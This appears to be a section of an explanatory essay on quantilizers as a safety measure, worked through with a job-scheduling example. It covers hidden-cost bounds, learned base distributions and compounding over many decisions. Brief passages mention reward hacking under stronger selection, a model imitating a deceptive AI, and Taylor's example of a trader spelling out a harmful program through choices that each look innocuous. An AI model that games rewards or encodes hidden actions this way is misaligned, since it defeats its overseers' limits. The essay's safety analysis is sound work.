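The factor of a trillion applies to hidden costs that can depend on the whole schedule in any way. In the same discussion, the objector suggested considering only costs that a program could learn efficiently. The designer could then train the sampler against another program that looks for a cost of this kind that the sampler makes much worse. If it found none, the designer would have some evidence of safety, though only against harms that the program could learn.

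A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose all harm comes from pairs of jobs that run one directly after the other, as with the dust, and the harms from different pairs add up. In a random order of 20 jobs, job A runs directly before job B with probability 1/20. No sampler can raise that probability above 1, so even a solver that always returns the optimum causes at most 20 times the expected harm of the base distribution, however small q is. For harms that need three particular jobs in a row, the factor is at most 380.

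The planner can also test for this kind of bias by counting how often each pair occurs in a few thousand draws. But someone has to judge whether the harm has this structure. If the harm depends on the complete order, both the better guarantee and the test lose their value.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

An essay from 2021, listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry, argues that a quantilizer with q = 2^−n performs about as well as an ordinary optimizer that can output only n bits. The argument has two parts:

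- **The optimizer can match the quantilizer.** Take a fixed list of random plans. Among the first few times 2^n plans, at least one almost certainly belongs to the top fraction 2^−n. The optimizer can specify its position in the list with slightly more than n bits.
- **The quantilizer can match the optimizer.** Suppose the base distribution gives every plan that n bits can describe a probability of at least about 2^−n. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q then scores at least as well as the best of those plans.

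The essay treats a short output as an inadequate safety measure and therefore considers quantilizers a failure.

For job orders with a uniform base, the second part doesn't hold. "Shortest job first" is a very short description, but with 20 jobs that order has a base probability of one in 2.4 × 10^18. The first part holds, and it roughly shows how much freedom 40 bits allow, since 62 bits can specify any order of 20 jobs.

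However, this argument is only about scores, not hidden cost. An optimizer with a fixed list picks the same schedule every time, even if that schedule is harmful, while a quantilizer spreads its choices over the near-optimal set. If the optimizer gets a new random list for each decision, it becomes a best-of-n sampler, with a limit on hidden cost similar to the quantilizer's. The objection therefore doesn't refute the guarantee, but it is another reason to doubt that the guarantee is worth much when n is large.

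### Learning the base distribution from past schedules

A better base distribution can make a tiny q unnecessary. If experienced dispatchers choose a near-optimal schedule one time in eight, the planner needs only three bits of optimization pressure instead of 40. The factor 1/q is then 8, and an exact draw takes eight attempts on average.

With a poor base, the planner faces a choice that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes for learned policies. Keeping a system close to a weak reference policy limits its performance, but a system allowed to move further away can exploit errors in the reward.

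If each day brings different jobs, the planner can't use past schedules directly as the base and has to train a model to predict what the dispatchers would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) examines this approach for a language model that imitates human plans. Jermyn thinks a quantilizer adds too few bits of optimization to such a model to justify the number of draws it needs. As q falls, the outputs also become less like the human behaviour that justified trusting the model. Jermyn's most worrying case is a model that ends up imitating a deceptive AI instead of a capable person.

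One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, not safer than the model they draw from. This seems right for a dispatcher whose alternative is an ordinary solver. The reader also thought that flaws in the training data matter more than the statistical effect of selecting the best draws.

The model's errors set a lower limit on q. Suppose the model gives a total probability of 0.1% to high-scoring schedules that no dispatcher would choose. These schedules make up at most 0.8% of the draws at q = 1/8, but up to 10% at q = 1% and possibly all of them at q = 0.1%. Sampling exactly from this model doesn't help, because the quantilizer's cap is a multiple of the model's probabilities, which are wrong.

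*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a more cautious imitator for systems that a KL penalty keeps close to a trusted policy. Roughly, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. If one of those models is correct, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the person's true probabilities. But the lowest probabilities can add up to much less than 1, or even to zero, so the system may need to keep asking a human for help.

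A planner could use the same idea with a quantilizer by replacing the base probability in the cap with the lowest plausible one. If these lowest probabilities add up to 0.3 and q = 1/2, the capped probabilities can add up to at most 0.6, so the system would have to refer at least 40% of its decisions to a dispatcher.

A model can also be so accurate that it predicts a dispatcher's choice with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Combining records from several dispatchers would help, as would varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the jobs on the screen.

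Even with a good base, the planner is still tempted to lower q. *Embedded Agency* warns that doing so will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways the true reward can respond to stronger selection. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The measured score improves in every case, so the planner can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

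### Planning in parts

Limiting the optimization pressure on each decision doesn't limit the pressure on all of them together. A factory, for example, makes a new schedule every day, and a large company may plan each depot separately.

In Taylor's example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that treats both games as one decision draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. A quantilizer that treats them separately draws each number from between 0.875 and 1, a region that contains 1/64 of all pairs. If those are the only harmful pairs, separate draws cause 64 times the base distribution's expected harm, while the joint draw causes 8 times.

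The effect is larger over a working week. Suppose the four jobs recur on five days, and a machine breaks only if 1234 runs on all five. Uniform draws from the near-optimal set produce that sequence once in 3,125 weeks, which is 4.8^5, or about 2,548, times as often as random orders would. The planner can restore the original factor of 4.8 by choosing a larger q for each day, or by drawing whole weeks and keeping the best 5/24 of them:

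| Method | Average total completion time per day | Largest factor for any hidden cost over the week |
|---|---|---|
| Separate days, q = 5/24 | 21.0 hours | 2,548 |
| Separate days, q = 0.73 | 23.7 hours | 4.8 |
| Whole weeks, q = 5/24 | 23.2 hours | 4.8 |

For the same guarantee, drawing whole weeks gives a better average than drawing separate days, but it still loses more than two hours a day compared with the original plan.

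If the week's hidden cost is the sum of the daily costs, the planner doesn't have to make this sacrifice. Each day's expected hidden cost is at most 4.8 times that of the base distribution, so the same is true of the total. Taylor warns that this assumption can be dangerous. Suppose a system buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and runs them as a program. Each choice has a base probability of 1/2, so none is unusual, but together they could spell out a harmful program. Independent random choices would almost never do so, but a limit applied to each choice separately wouldn't prevent a system from doing it deliberately.

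If the hidden cost is a sum of non-negative terms that each depend on at most two days, and each day is drawn independently, the factor is at most (1/q)², or about 23 for q = 5/24, whether the plan covers a week or a year. If each term can depend on up to k days, the factor is at most (1/q)^k. A planner who worries about a driver working three late shifts in a row can use k = 3.

Sampler bias multiplies in the same way. An M of 1.1 is harmless for one schedule, but over 250 working days it can increase the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of 1.1^250, or about 22 billion. If no harm depends on more than two days, the bias can increase the probability of any given harm by a factor of at most 1.21.
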